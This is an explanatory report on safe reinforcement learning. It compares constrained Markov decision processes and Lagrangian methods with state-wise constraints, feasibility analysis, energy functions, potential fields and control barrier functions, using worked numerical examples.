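# Safe Reinforcement Learning Outside the Constrained Markov Decision Process: Energy Functions and Other Alternatives to Lagrangian Methods

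## What a constrained learning problem is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a task by trial and error. The program, or agent, acts in an environment, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. Engineers use the technique for games, robots, self-driving cars and training language models. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid harmful events, such as collisions. Most work in the field caps the average amount of unsafe behaviour. Other methods, many of them from control engineering (the study of how to steer machines and processes), require safety at every step. The choice affects how many violations remain and how much the designers must know about the environment beforehand.

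### States, rewards and value functions

When a self-driving car follows another car, for example, the state s describes the current situation by the speeds of both cars and the gap between them. The action a is how hard the car brakes or accelerates. A policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action in each state. It can pick a single action or assign a probability π(a|s) to each possible action. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r, for instance one point per metre travelled. One run from start to finish is an episode.

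This set-up is called a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor γ and a transition rule P(s′|s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Papers rooted in control engineering often use a deterministic rule instead, sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ), so that each action in a given state has exactly one outcome. This makes it much easier to give guarantees that hold at every step.

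The agent looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E means the average over all the episodes that the policy could produce, and the sum runs over the time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when an episode has no natural end.

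An action that brings a high immediate reward can still lead to bad outcomes later, so learning algorithms rely on value functions, which measure long-run consequences. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al., 2022) gives the standard definitions. V(s) is the expected total discounted reward from following the policy from state s onward. Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better it is to take a in state s than to follow the policy there.

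Computing these functions exactly is infeasible in large problems, so most algorithms train a second neural network, the critic, to estimate them from experience, and then shift the policy towards actions with high estimates. A safety critic works the same way, but it estimates the future harm that follows an action instead of the future reward. A guarantee that relies on a safety critic can fail if the estimate is wrong. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) notes this weakness in several of the methods it surveys.

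### A cap on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a second signal to the MDP. The cost c(s, a) is a non-negative number, separate from the reward, that records unsafe events. It is often 1 for an unsafe step and 0 otherwise. The designer sets a budget d, and the problem becomes:

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) = E[ Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d.

Some versions discount the cost as they do the reward, which can make unsafe steps late in an episode count for very little. At γ = 0.99, an unsafe step at t = 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at t = 0 in a discounted total measured from the start of the episode. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) trains its value functions on discounted totals but uses undiscounted totals for evaluation.

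Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give two reasons for using a separate cost instead of subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. First, nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the required level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty does not ensure that the agent meets the requirement throughout training, even if the final policy is safe. Lagrangian methods, the usual way to solve a CMDP, address the first problem by automatically raising the penalty while the cost exceeds the budget and lowering it otherwise.

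Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost brings no meaningful benefit, and a threshold captures this well. They also expect cost functions to transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building. They acknowledge the standing criticism that a designer can misspecify the cost as well as the reward. This applies to every approach that requires a person to define what is unsafe, including the step-by-step ones.

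### A limit at every step

The state-wise problem replaces the budget with a constraint function g(s), a number that is zero or less when state s is acceptable and positive when it is not. For the car, with a required gap of 5 metres, g(s) = 5 − gap. The problem is then:

maximise J(π) subject to g(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t ≥ 0.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this form because a CMDP bounds only the total, so an agent can break a rule at some steps and still keep the total within its limit. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that holds a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. A single release in mid-air is a complete failure, even if the robot behaves carefully the rest of the time.

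Other requirements are cumulative. In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) describe an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The requirement applies to total consumption, and a limit on each step would rule out useful bursts of speed without making the car safer.

Suppose, for example, that the budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. A steady policy is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode. An erratic policy is safe in 19 episodes out of 20 and unsafe for 500 steps in the remaining one. Both policies have an expected cost of 25, so they satisfy the CMDP even though they violate the state-wise constraint.

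*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* gives a similar example of a policy with zero cost in 90 out of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost of 10 is under a budget of 25, but one episode in ten costs four times that budget. A Lagrangian method that acts on the mean treats this policy the same as one that costs 10 in every episode.

Testing may not reveal the difference either. About 60% of the time, ten test episodes of the erratic policy above will include no bad episode, and its measured cost will be zero. As *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, calculating the expected cost exactly would require infinitely many episodes, so in practice reported expected costs are estimates.

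### Constraints between the two

Several other constraints lie between a cap on the average and a limit at every step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven formulations. The table lists three of them alongside the CMDP and applies each to the steady and erratic policies, with d = 25. "Almost surely" means with probability 1, and P stands for probability.

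| Constraint | Formula | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative (the CMDP): the average total stays within budget | E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | Passes | Passes |
| Joint chance: an episode rarely contains any unsafe state | P(some sₜ is unsafe) ≤ δ | Fails for any δ below 1 | Passes if δ is 0.05 or more |
| Almost-sure cumulative: every episode stays within budget | P(Σ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1 | Passes | Fails |
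| Almost-sure at each step: no step exceeds the limit w | P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ w) = 1 for every t | Fails for any w below 1 | Fails for any w below 1 |

The middle two rows rank the policies in opposite orders. A joint chance constraint is suitable when a single violation, such as a crash, ruins the episode, because it ignores how long the violation lasts. An almost-sure cumulative constraint suits the electric car, whose battery has to last on every trip, not just on average. If the cost is 1 whenever g(s) is positive and the limit is w = 0, the bottom row is the state-wise constraint for an environment with random transitions.

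Some of these formulations can be converted into others. For example, *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a cost function for which a cap on cumulative cost implies a joint chance constraint, but the converse does not hold.

Wachi and colleagues also describe a limit on the expected cost of each step, E[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ w, which is easy to confuse with the bottom row of the table. It stops a policy from offsetting a bad step against a good one within an episode, but it still averages over episodes. The erratic policy would satisfy this limit with w = 0.05, because at any step at most one episode in 20 is unsafe. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023), for example, describes state-wise constraints as requiring full compliance at each time step, but then aims to satisfy them in expectation.

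Stricter constraints usually reduce reward. Wachi and colleagues observe that almost-sure formulations tend to give more safety and less reward than expectation-based ones, and they say the choice depends on how much safety the application needs.

### What "outside the CMDP" means

This report uses "CMDP" in its narrow sense, to mean an MDP with a cap on expected total cost. A method is outside the CMDP if its safety requirement takes another form, most often a condition on every step. Such methods still assume the states, actions, rewards and transitions of an ordinary MDP.

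Many authors use the term CMDP more broadly. Wachi and colleagues treat all seven of their formulations as CMDPs with different constraints. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez allow the constrained quantity to be any statistical measure of the cost, and Zhao and colleagues call the state-wise problem a special type of CMDP. The title of *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) also applies the term to step-wise constraints, although the paper stresses that under its constraint a low cost at one step cannot make up for a high cost at another. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, present the state-wise problem as an alternative to the CMDP. Readers can therefore infer little about safety from the claim that an algorithm "solves a CMDP" without seeing the formula for the constraint.

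The choice of formulation is also separate from the choice of solver. For example, Zhang and colleagues still use Lagrange multipliers, but apply them to state-wise constraints, with a neural network that outputs a different multiplier for each state.

### Safe now, but not for long

A policy cannot satisfy g(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step by checking only the present state. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that follows another too fast. The following car will not collide at the next step, but its brakes are too weak to prevent a collision later.

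For example, suppose the vehicle ahead has stopped, and our car is travelling at 30 metres per second and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 30² ÷ (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop, plus the required gap of 5 metres. At a distance of 60 metres, g(s) is −55, which looks very safe. Yet even with full braking, the car will come within 5 metres of the stopped vehicle about two and a half seconds later.

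The feasible set is the set of states from which some policy can avoid violations forever. In this example, it contains the states in which the distance is at least 5 + v²/12 metres, where v is the speed. It is smaller than the set of states with g(s) ≤ 0. The states with g(s) ≤ 0 that are outside the feasible set are dangerous because no policy can prevent a later violation, even though the constraint is still satisfied.

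A state can be feasible but unsafe under a particular policy, for example one that brakes too late. In an emergency braking task, Yang and colleagues found that a policy trained for 50 steps drove into states from which a violation was inevitable, but after 10,000 steps its path stayed within the constraint. They say the region a policy can keep safe typically starts small and expands during training.

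A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves. The set of states with a gap of more than 5 metres is not forward invariant, even under the best possible braking. The feasible set is forward invariant under a policy that always brakes in time. Forward invariance turns a requirement about the whole future into one about the next step, because a car inside such a set only has to choose an action that keeps it there. Much of the work outside the CMDP consists of finding a suitable set and enforcing this one-step condition.

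### Safe during training, or only afterwards

The constraints above do not specify whether they must hold during training or only afterward. Zhao and colleagues divide methods into those that reach safety after convergence, when the policy has stopped changing, and those that are also safe during training. A method in the first group may violate the constraints many times during training, which hardly matters in a simulator but means real accidents on a physical robot.

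Safety during training is harder to achieve because the agent has to avoid danger before it has learned where the danger is. Zhao and colleagues describe two solutions. The first is to confine the agent to behaviour that designers already know to be safe, which takes a lot of prior knowledge about the environment. The second is to start the agent with a safe policy and let it explore further only as it gathers evidence that this is safe, which takes less prior knowledge but makes exploration more cautious. Wachi and colleagues discuss a third option, in which the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and does not interact with the real environment during training.

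Ray and colleagues measure safety during training with the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the total number of steps. With a budget of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost rate of 0.025 or less means that the average cost per training episode was within budget. They admit that the measure is flawed, because a run that swings between very safe and very unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a stable one.

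A method described as "safe during training" can still allow violations. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the term means that every policy the agent executes has an expected cost within the budget, though an individual episode can exceed it. To compare two safety claims, a reader needs to know which constraint each one refers to and from what point in training it applies.

### Two meanings of energy

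The word "energy" has two unrelated meanings in this field. In control engineering, an energy function φ(s) measures how dangerous a state is. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, summarise the idea as "the lower, the safer", with φ(s) ≤ 0 for safe states. They apply this description to several older methods, in which the function is called a potential function, a safety index or a barrier function. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets two conditions for a good energy function: low-energy states must be safe, and some available action must always be able to lower the energy.

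The second condition distinguishes φ from g. The car at 60 metres has a very low g, but a sound energy function must be positive there, because no action can keep the car safe. An energy function must therefore account for speed and braking power as well as distance.

Throughout, φ(s) ≤ 0 means that the state s is safe. Papers on control barrier functions, a widely used kind of energy function, reverse the sign and use a barrier function b = −φ, so b(s) ≥ 0 means safe.

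The other meaning comes from statistical physics and concerns actions instead of states. An action energy E(s, a) is a score that determines how often a policy picks each action, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(−E(s, a)). Lower energy makes an action more likely. If a policy chooses between two actions with energies of 0 and 2, it picks the first about 88% of the time and the second about 12%. An unsafe action can have a low action energy because it earns a lot of reward. A high action energy does not rule an action out, since any finite score leaves it some probability. In this report, "energy" alone refers to danger over states, and "action energy" refers to the statistical score.

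### Five positions

Researchers use five main approaches to make reinforcement learning safe. Lagrangian methods keep the cap on expected total cost and learn during training how heavily to penalise unsafe behaviour. Energy-function methods restrict the agent at each step to actions that keep danger from increasing, or train the policy to respect the same restriction. Reachability methods estimate the worst value of g that lies ahead of each state, and so try to learn the feasible set itself. Shields and other safety filters leave the policy unchanged and add a separate component that replaces or corrects unsafe actions before the agent takes them. The remaining methods change the task's rewards, states or rules for ending an episode so that an ordinary learning algorithm avoids danger without a separate constraint.

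## Limiting expected cost with a Lagrange multiplier

To use a Lagrangian method, the designer only has to supply a cost signal and a budget d. The agent learns the rest from experience, without a model of the environment, a constraint function or a safe initial policy.

A cap on expected cost, or budget, also makes sense in some settings where a limit at every step does not. If other drivers can swerve at random, every policy may carry a small risk of collision, so no policy can satisfy a rule that forbids collisions. A budget can still be used to separate better policies from worse ones. Other harms are acceptable in moderation. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) gives the example of wear on a robot's parts, and adds that designers cannot always express such limits as rules about states or actions. Moghimi and Ávila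 Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, built a Lagrangian agent that accepts a new budget after training, so a designer can see how much reward each increase adds.

The formulation has a well-developed theory, set out in Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. For example, if the states and actions are finite and the transition rule is known, linear programming finds an optimal policy, as Achiam, Held and colleagues note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). Wachi and colleagues attribute the CMDP's popularity partly to expected total cost having the same mathematical form as expected total reward. An algorithm built to maximise reward can therefore handle cost with few changes. Developers have applied the same approach to language models under the name Safe RLHF.

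### Turning the budget into a price

The Lagrangian combines the reward and the constraint in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit of cost. For any fixed λ, maximising L over policies is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. The dual problem is to find the λ that makes the maximum of L as low as possible.

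Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast route earns a reward of 100 at an expected cost of 60, and the slow route earns 40 at no cost. The budget d is 25. If we leave out the constant λd, the fast route scores 100 − 60λ and the slow route scores 40. The fast route therefore scores higher when λ is below 1, and the slow route scores higher when λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the two tie at 40, and adding back λd = 25 gives L = 65. The best policy within the budget takes the fast route in 25 out of every 60 episodes, and it also earns 65 on average.

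This agreement between the two answers is called a zero duality gap. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves that it holds for CMDPs with bounded rewards and costs under Slater's condition, which requires that some policy strictly satisfy the constraint. The result is surprising because the problem is not convex in the policy, and non-convex problems often have a gap. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained learning is no harder than ordinary learning, apart from finding λ. However, the theorem applies to optimization over all policies, and a neural network can represent only some of them.

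Like the erratic policy described earlier, the robot's best policy meets the budget only on average. Its cost is 60, more than twice the budget, in about 42% of episodes and zero in the rest.

In practice, training alternates between two small steps. With θ for the parameters of the policy network, and η and K for the step sizes, the updates are:

θ ← θ + η (∇J − λ∇C)

λ ← max(0, λ + K (C − d)).

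The first update moves the policy towards more reward and less cost, with the cost weighted by the current λ. The second changes λ by K times the difference between the measured cost and the budget. With K = 0.01, a measured cost of 60 and a budget of 25, λ rises by 0.01 × 35 = 0.35. If the cost later drops to 15 and stays there, λ falls by 0.10 per update until it reaches zero.

### PPO-Lagrangian and CPO

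PPO-Lagrangian applies these updates to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can shift the probability of an action. PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive. PPO-Lagrangian replaces the reward advantage with A_r − λA_c, where A_r and A_c are the advantages for reward and cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this takes relatively small changes to the code.

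Suppose that accelerating has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. At λ = 0.5 the combined advantage is 0.5, so the policy accelerates more often. The rise of 0.35 in the example above brings λ to 0.85 and the combined advantage to −0.55, so the policy accelerates less often.

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced, does not carry a slowly changing λ from one update to the next. It tries to keep every new policy within the budget by solving a small constrained problem at each update:

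maximise E[A_r(s, a)] subject to C(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and KL(π, πₖ) ≤ δ.

Here πₖ is the current policy, and the averages use the states it visits and the actions the new policy would take. The first constraint limits the new policy's predicted cost. The second limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to keep the new policy close to the current one, where the prediction is more reliable.

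Achiam and colleagues prove that the new policy's cost can exceed the budget by at most √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. This bound can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows an excess of 140, although the discounted total cost cannot exceed 100 if each step's cost is between 0 and 1. They also derive an update that guarantees the cost stays within the budget, but they expect its steps to be too small for practical use.

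### The Safety Gym comparison of 2019

Ray and colleagues compared these methods on OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks. Three robots (a point, a car and a four-legged walker) each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. Each pairing of robot and task had two densities of hazards, which made 18 environments, and the layout changed randomly every episode. The limit was 25 unsafe steps per episode of 1,000 steps. The study also included trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the algorithm that CPO extends, with and without a Lagrange multiplier.

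The table gives averages over the 18 environments at the end of training, relative to unconstrained PPO. Excess cost is the amount by which the average episode cost exceeds the budget. The cost rate is measured over all of training.

| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
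| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all the excess cost but lost two-thirds or more of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward but missed the budget in almost every environment, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. The missed budgets contradicted the 2017 results for CPO, even though Joshua Achiam co-wrote both papers. The walking robot was the hardest case, and PPO-Lagrangian earned no reward with it on average, although unconstrained PPO taught it to walk.

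The comparison has some weaknesses. Each result comes from three training runs, the researchers tuned the settings by hand, and they left out a learned failure predictor that the original CPO experiments used. Other groups have since rerun the same baselines.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

Updates to the multiplier λ respond to past costs, so they lag behind the current cost. λ keeps rising while the cost is over budget, so it is at its peak when the cost returns to the budget, and it continues to push the cost down. It starts to fall only once the cost is below the budget, and by the time it is low enough to allow more reward, the cost is rising again.

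The two-route example shows this in its simplest form. Let x = C − d be the excess cost. Each extra unit of expected cost brings one extra unit of reward, so the policy update pushes x up when λ is below 1 and down when λ is above 1. In continuous time, with the policy's step size set to 1, the two updates become:

dx/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = Kx.

Together they give d²x/dt² = −Kx, the equation of a weight on a frictionless spring, so the cost swings above and below the budget forever. In general, the equation also has a friction term, which depends on the curvature of the reward and cost as functions of the policy. Following a 1988 analysis, Stooke and colleagues show that the swings die out if this friction is always positive.

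Their remedy comes from control engineering. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) sets its output from the present error, the sum of past errors and the rate of change. The standard price update uses only the sum. Stooke and colleagues replace it with:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂).

Here Δ is the current excess, I is the running sum of past excesses, which cannot go below zero, and ∂ is the increase in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term vanishes as soon as the cost returns to the budget. It adds friction to the spring equation, which becomes d²x/dt² + K_P dx/dt + K_I x = 0. The derivative term raises the multiplier while the cost is still rising towards the budget.

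In Safety Gym, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most environments with the standard update. A larger step size for λ reduced the oscillation, but it also reduced reward because λ jumped between extremes. Adding the proportional term damped the oscillation and kept reward high over a wide range of step sizes. In four environments with different robots, it also lowered total violations during training for all but the largest step sizes. In a test with the walking robot, the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

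*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) continues this work with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates the combined effect of everything that disturbs the cost and compensates for it. The standard and PID updates can be written as special cases of this controller. The evidence so far comes only from simulation.

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that λ can change abruptly even without noise in the cost estimate. If an algorithm picks the exact best λ for a fixed policy, up to some maximum, it picks zero when the cost is just below the budget and the maximum when the cost is just above it. Adding a term (μ/2)λ² to the problem of choosing λ makes the response gradual, with λ = (C − d)/μ above the budget. The drawback is that λ is then positive only while the cost is over budget. In the two-route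 example, where the correct λ is 1, the cost would settle at μ above the budget. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term in their controller to remove this kind of lasting violation.

### Sensitivity to the multiplier's settings

The correct multiplier λ depends on the units of reward and cost. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 10, the best policy stays the same but the correct λ is 10 times higher. Stooke and colleagues found that scaling rewards up or down by a factor of 10 changed training dramatically. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient made the learning curves nearly identical.

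*CSPO* (2026), which introduces a competing algorithm, tested how PPO-Lagrangian depends on the starting value and step size of λ. A high starting value often led to overcautious policies, and a low one could cause long periods of constraint violation or oscillating costs. PPO-Lagrangian was also more sensitive to the step size than the competing algorithm was.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on agents that adapt to a task from the episodes in their input. The agents kept more than 75% of the reward they earned with no penalty for multipliers up to 1 in a simple grid task, up to 10 in two robot tasks and up to 30 in the other two. A multiplier that preserves most of the reward in one task can therefore remove much of it in another, which is a good reason to learn λ instead of fixing it, and to check the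 result for each task.

### ALGD: the Lagrangian as an action energy

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, trace part of the instability to the shape of the Lagrangian. Their method, Augmented Lagrangian-Guided Diffusion (ALGD), keeps the budget and the multiplier but changes how the policy turns them into actions.

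Most policies for continuous actions use a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, a Gaussian centred between the two options makes heading towards the obstacle the most likely action. A diffusion policy can represent both options. It produces an action by refining random noise over several steps.

To guide these steps, Cheng and colleagues define a Lagrangian for each action, where Q is the expected future reward and Q_c the expected future cost:

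L(s, a, λ) = −Q(s, a) + λ (Q_c(s, a) − d).

The algorithm then uses L as an action energy, so that π(a|s) is proportional to exp(−L/β), where β controls how random the policy is. Each refinement step moves the action in a direction that lowers its energy. During training, the algorithm finds this direction by sampling several nearby actions and averaging their energy gradients, with more weight on low-energy actions. A neural network learns to reproduce this average, so the agent does not need the extra samples when it acts.

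The plain Lagrangian guides the action poorly for two reasons. First, the estimates of Q and Q_c are irregular early in training, and so are the gradients that steer the action. Second, changes in λ reshape the whole distribution. Suppose that β = 1, the budget is 25, and the agent can choose between a risky action with Q = 10 and Q_c = 30 and a cautious one with Q = 8 and Q_c = 20. The agent takes the risky action about 88% of the time at λ = 0 and about 5% of the time at λ = 0.5, so an oscillating multiplier would switch it back and forth between the two actions.

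ALGD uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard tool in optimisation since 1969:

L_A = −Q + ( max(0, λ + ρ(Q_c − d))² − λ² ) / (2ρ).

Near or above the budget, this equals L plus an extra penalty of (ρ/2)(Q_c − d)². The penalty curves the energy upwards around the budget, which smooths the gradients there and steers actions back towards lower cost. It also works before λ has risen. In the example, with λ = 0 and ρ = 1, the risky action has an energy of 2.5 and the cautious one −8, so the agent takes the risky action about once in 36,000 choices.

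Cheng and colleagues offer a proof that the extra term leaves the optimal policy unchanged at the correct λ. The proof assumes that λ(Q_c − d) = 0 for every action the policy takes, but in a CMDP this only has to hold on average. Suppose the state in the example is so rare that the overall cost stays within budget at λ = 0. The CMDP then permits the risky action, but the extra term still suppresses it. ALGD therefore appears to be stricter than the CMDP, because it penalises any action whose predicted future cost exceeds the budget. This strictness may account for some of its safety.

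The experiments covered Safety Gym navigation tasks and simulated walking and running tasks with speed limits, with ten training runs each. ALGD met the cost limit in every task, with rewards that Cheng and colleagues describe as competitive. Several other Lagrangian methods earned high rewards in some tasks but far exceeded the cost limit. A reachability method had low costs but also low rewards. Cheng and colleagues report learning curves but no table of final values, so the size of the differences is hard to judge.

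Other tests tried each of the two changes alone. A diffusion policy with the plain Lagrangian had an unstable λ and repeated violations. Adding the augmented term to a method with a Gaussian policy did not consistently improve results, so ALGD seems to need both parts. Values of the penalty strength ρ between 0.5 and 2 worked best, while smaller ones left training unstable and larger ones confined the policy to a few actions. ALGD took nearly three times as long to train as a comparable Lagrangian method. It has no proof of convergence for the full training process, and Cheng and colleagues tested it only in simulation.

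### Why a budget of zero is hard

For many hazards, the natural budget is zero. Since cost cannot be negative, an expected total of zero means that unsafe steps have zero probability. A CMDP with d = 0 can therefore, in principle, express a limit at every step, but it is difficult to solve.

With d = 0, the multiplier update becomes λ ← λ + KC. Since C is never negative, λ can never fall. If random exploration keeps the average cost at 2 per episode and K = 0.01, λ reaches 20 after 1,000 updates. Many implementations divide the objective by 1 + λ to keep the updates stable, which would leave the reward with less than 5% of the total weight. A PID controller can still lower the multiplier through its proportional and derivative terms, but its integral term can never fall either.

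Slater's condition also fails, because no policy can have a cost below zero. The proof of a zero duality gap then no longer applies, and the correct multiplier may not be finite. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) includes a proof that, if some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin m, the best multiplier is at most 1/m, with rewards suitably scaled. This bound grows without limit as m approaches zero. For example, if the best policy with expected cost C earns 40 + 10√C, then an agent with multiplier λ chooses an expected cost of 25/λ², which is above zero for every finite λ.

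*Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) proves that a Lagrangian method can reach zero violation by training against a slightly stricter limit than the real one. "Zero violation" here means that the expected total cost stays within the limit, and the proof assumes that some policy keeps it strictly below the limit. When the limit is zero, no stricter limit is possible. A small positive limit can make one possible, but it permits some violations.

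Large errors in the cost critic can also prevent safe learning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that this happened when the algorithm used the critic's estimates to set λ. Setting λ from the measured cost of each episode solved that problem, but the policy still relied on the critic to identify dangerous actions.

A critic trained on a cost of 0 or 1 learns about danger only from violations. A car that misses a pedestrian by a centimetre receives the same cost, zero, as one that passes ten metres away. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms which do not store old experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. As the policy becomes safer, these events become rarer, leaving the critic less to learn from. Stored experience helps preserve what the critic has learned, but the first violations still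 have to happen. A constraint function based on distance would distinguish the near miss from the wide pass before any collision.

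## Energy functions: restricting each action so that danger does not grow

An energy function φ(s) measures danger. Unlike a cost of 0 or 1, it rises as a robot approaches an obstacle, well before the robot gets too close. When φ(s) is high, energy-function methods allow only actions that do not increase it.

Engineers developed these methods for hand-programmed robots and later combined them with learning. The main argument for them is that safety does not depend on how good the policy is. The restriction applies to each action just before the robot takes it, so a policy that picks actions at random gets the same protection as a fully trained one.

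### Potential fields

In the early 1980s, most roboticists treated collision avoidance as a planning problem. A high-level program computed a path free of obstacles, and a low-level controller followed it. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, objected that the planning cycle was usually several orders of magnitude longer than the robot's response time. Khatib moved collision avoidance into the low-level controller so that the robot could react to moving obstacles.

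In this scheme, an artificial potential field, the robot moves as if the goal attracted it and obstacles repelled it. An obstacle at distance d has the repulsive potential

U(d) = ½ c (1/d − 1/d₀)² for d ≤ d₀, and zero beyond d₀.

In this section, d is distance, not the budget of a CMDP. The constant c sets the strength of the repulsion, and d₀ is the distance at which it begins. The repulsive force is the slope of U and grows steeply at close range. With c = 1 and d₀ = 2 metres, the force is 0.5 at 1 metre and 6 at half a metre. Khatib noted that d₀ should depend on the robot's speed and its ability to decelerate. He demonstrated the method on an industrial arm that used a camera to avoid moving obstacles.

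Attraction and repulsion can cancel out, and Khatib acknowledged that a robot may then stop before it reaches the goal. In *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields* (2020), Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues simulated a robot with two obstacles near its route. The robot reached the goal when d₀ was 1 or 0.25 metres, but it got stuck when d₀ was 0.5 metres and began to oscillate when d₀ was 0.1 metres.

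### From a force to a constraint

A control barrier function replaces the repulsive force with a limit on how fast danger may rise. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) argue in *Control Barrier Functions* that control theory has paid much less attention to safety than to reaching a target. They define safety as forward invariance, which means that a system that starts in the safe set stays in it, and they trace the idea to a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. By that theorem, if φ is smooth and its gradient is nonzero on the boundary φ = 0, the set φ ≤ 0 is forward invariant exactly when dφ/dt ≤ 0 everywhere on that boundary.

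Nagumo's condition does not restrict actions inside the set, so it gives a controller no reason to slow down before the boundary. Some later methods required that φ never rise anywhere in the set. That is needlessly strict, since a car 100 metres from an obstacle could not move any closer. The modern condition, in its simplest form, is

dφ/dt ≤ −αφ, with α > 0.

Deep inside the safe set, φ is very negative, so the right-hand side is large and φ may rise quickly. The limit falls to zero as the system approaches the boundary. Ames and colleagues also allow other increasing functions of φ in place of αφ. They show that if any controller can keep the system inside a closed and bounded set, φ satisfies the condition there for some choice of function, so this more general condition is no stricter than necessary.

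The controller then chooses the permitted action closest to the one the policy wants, a_w:

minimise ‖a − a_w‖² subject to dφ/dt ≤ −η(φ).

Wei and Liu use a limit on dφ/dt to unify several older methods, and *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* writes that limit as −η(φ). Here η sets how fast φ must fall or, where η is negative, how fast φ may rise.

Solving this problem is easy for the many machines whose motion follows ds/dt = f(s) + G(s)a. Here f describes how the state changes without any action, and G describes the effect of the action. By the chain rule,

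dφ/dt = ∇φ·f(s) + ∇φ·G(s)a,

where ∇φ is the slope of φ with respect to the state. The action enters only linearly, so a flat boundary separates permitted actions from forbidden ones. The permitted actions form the safe action set. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers can solve fast enough for real-time control.

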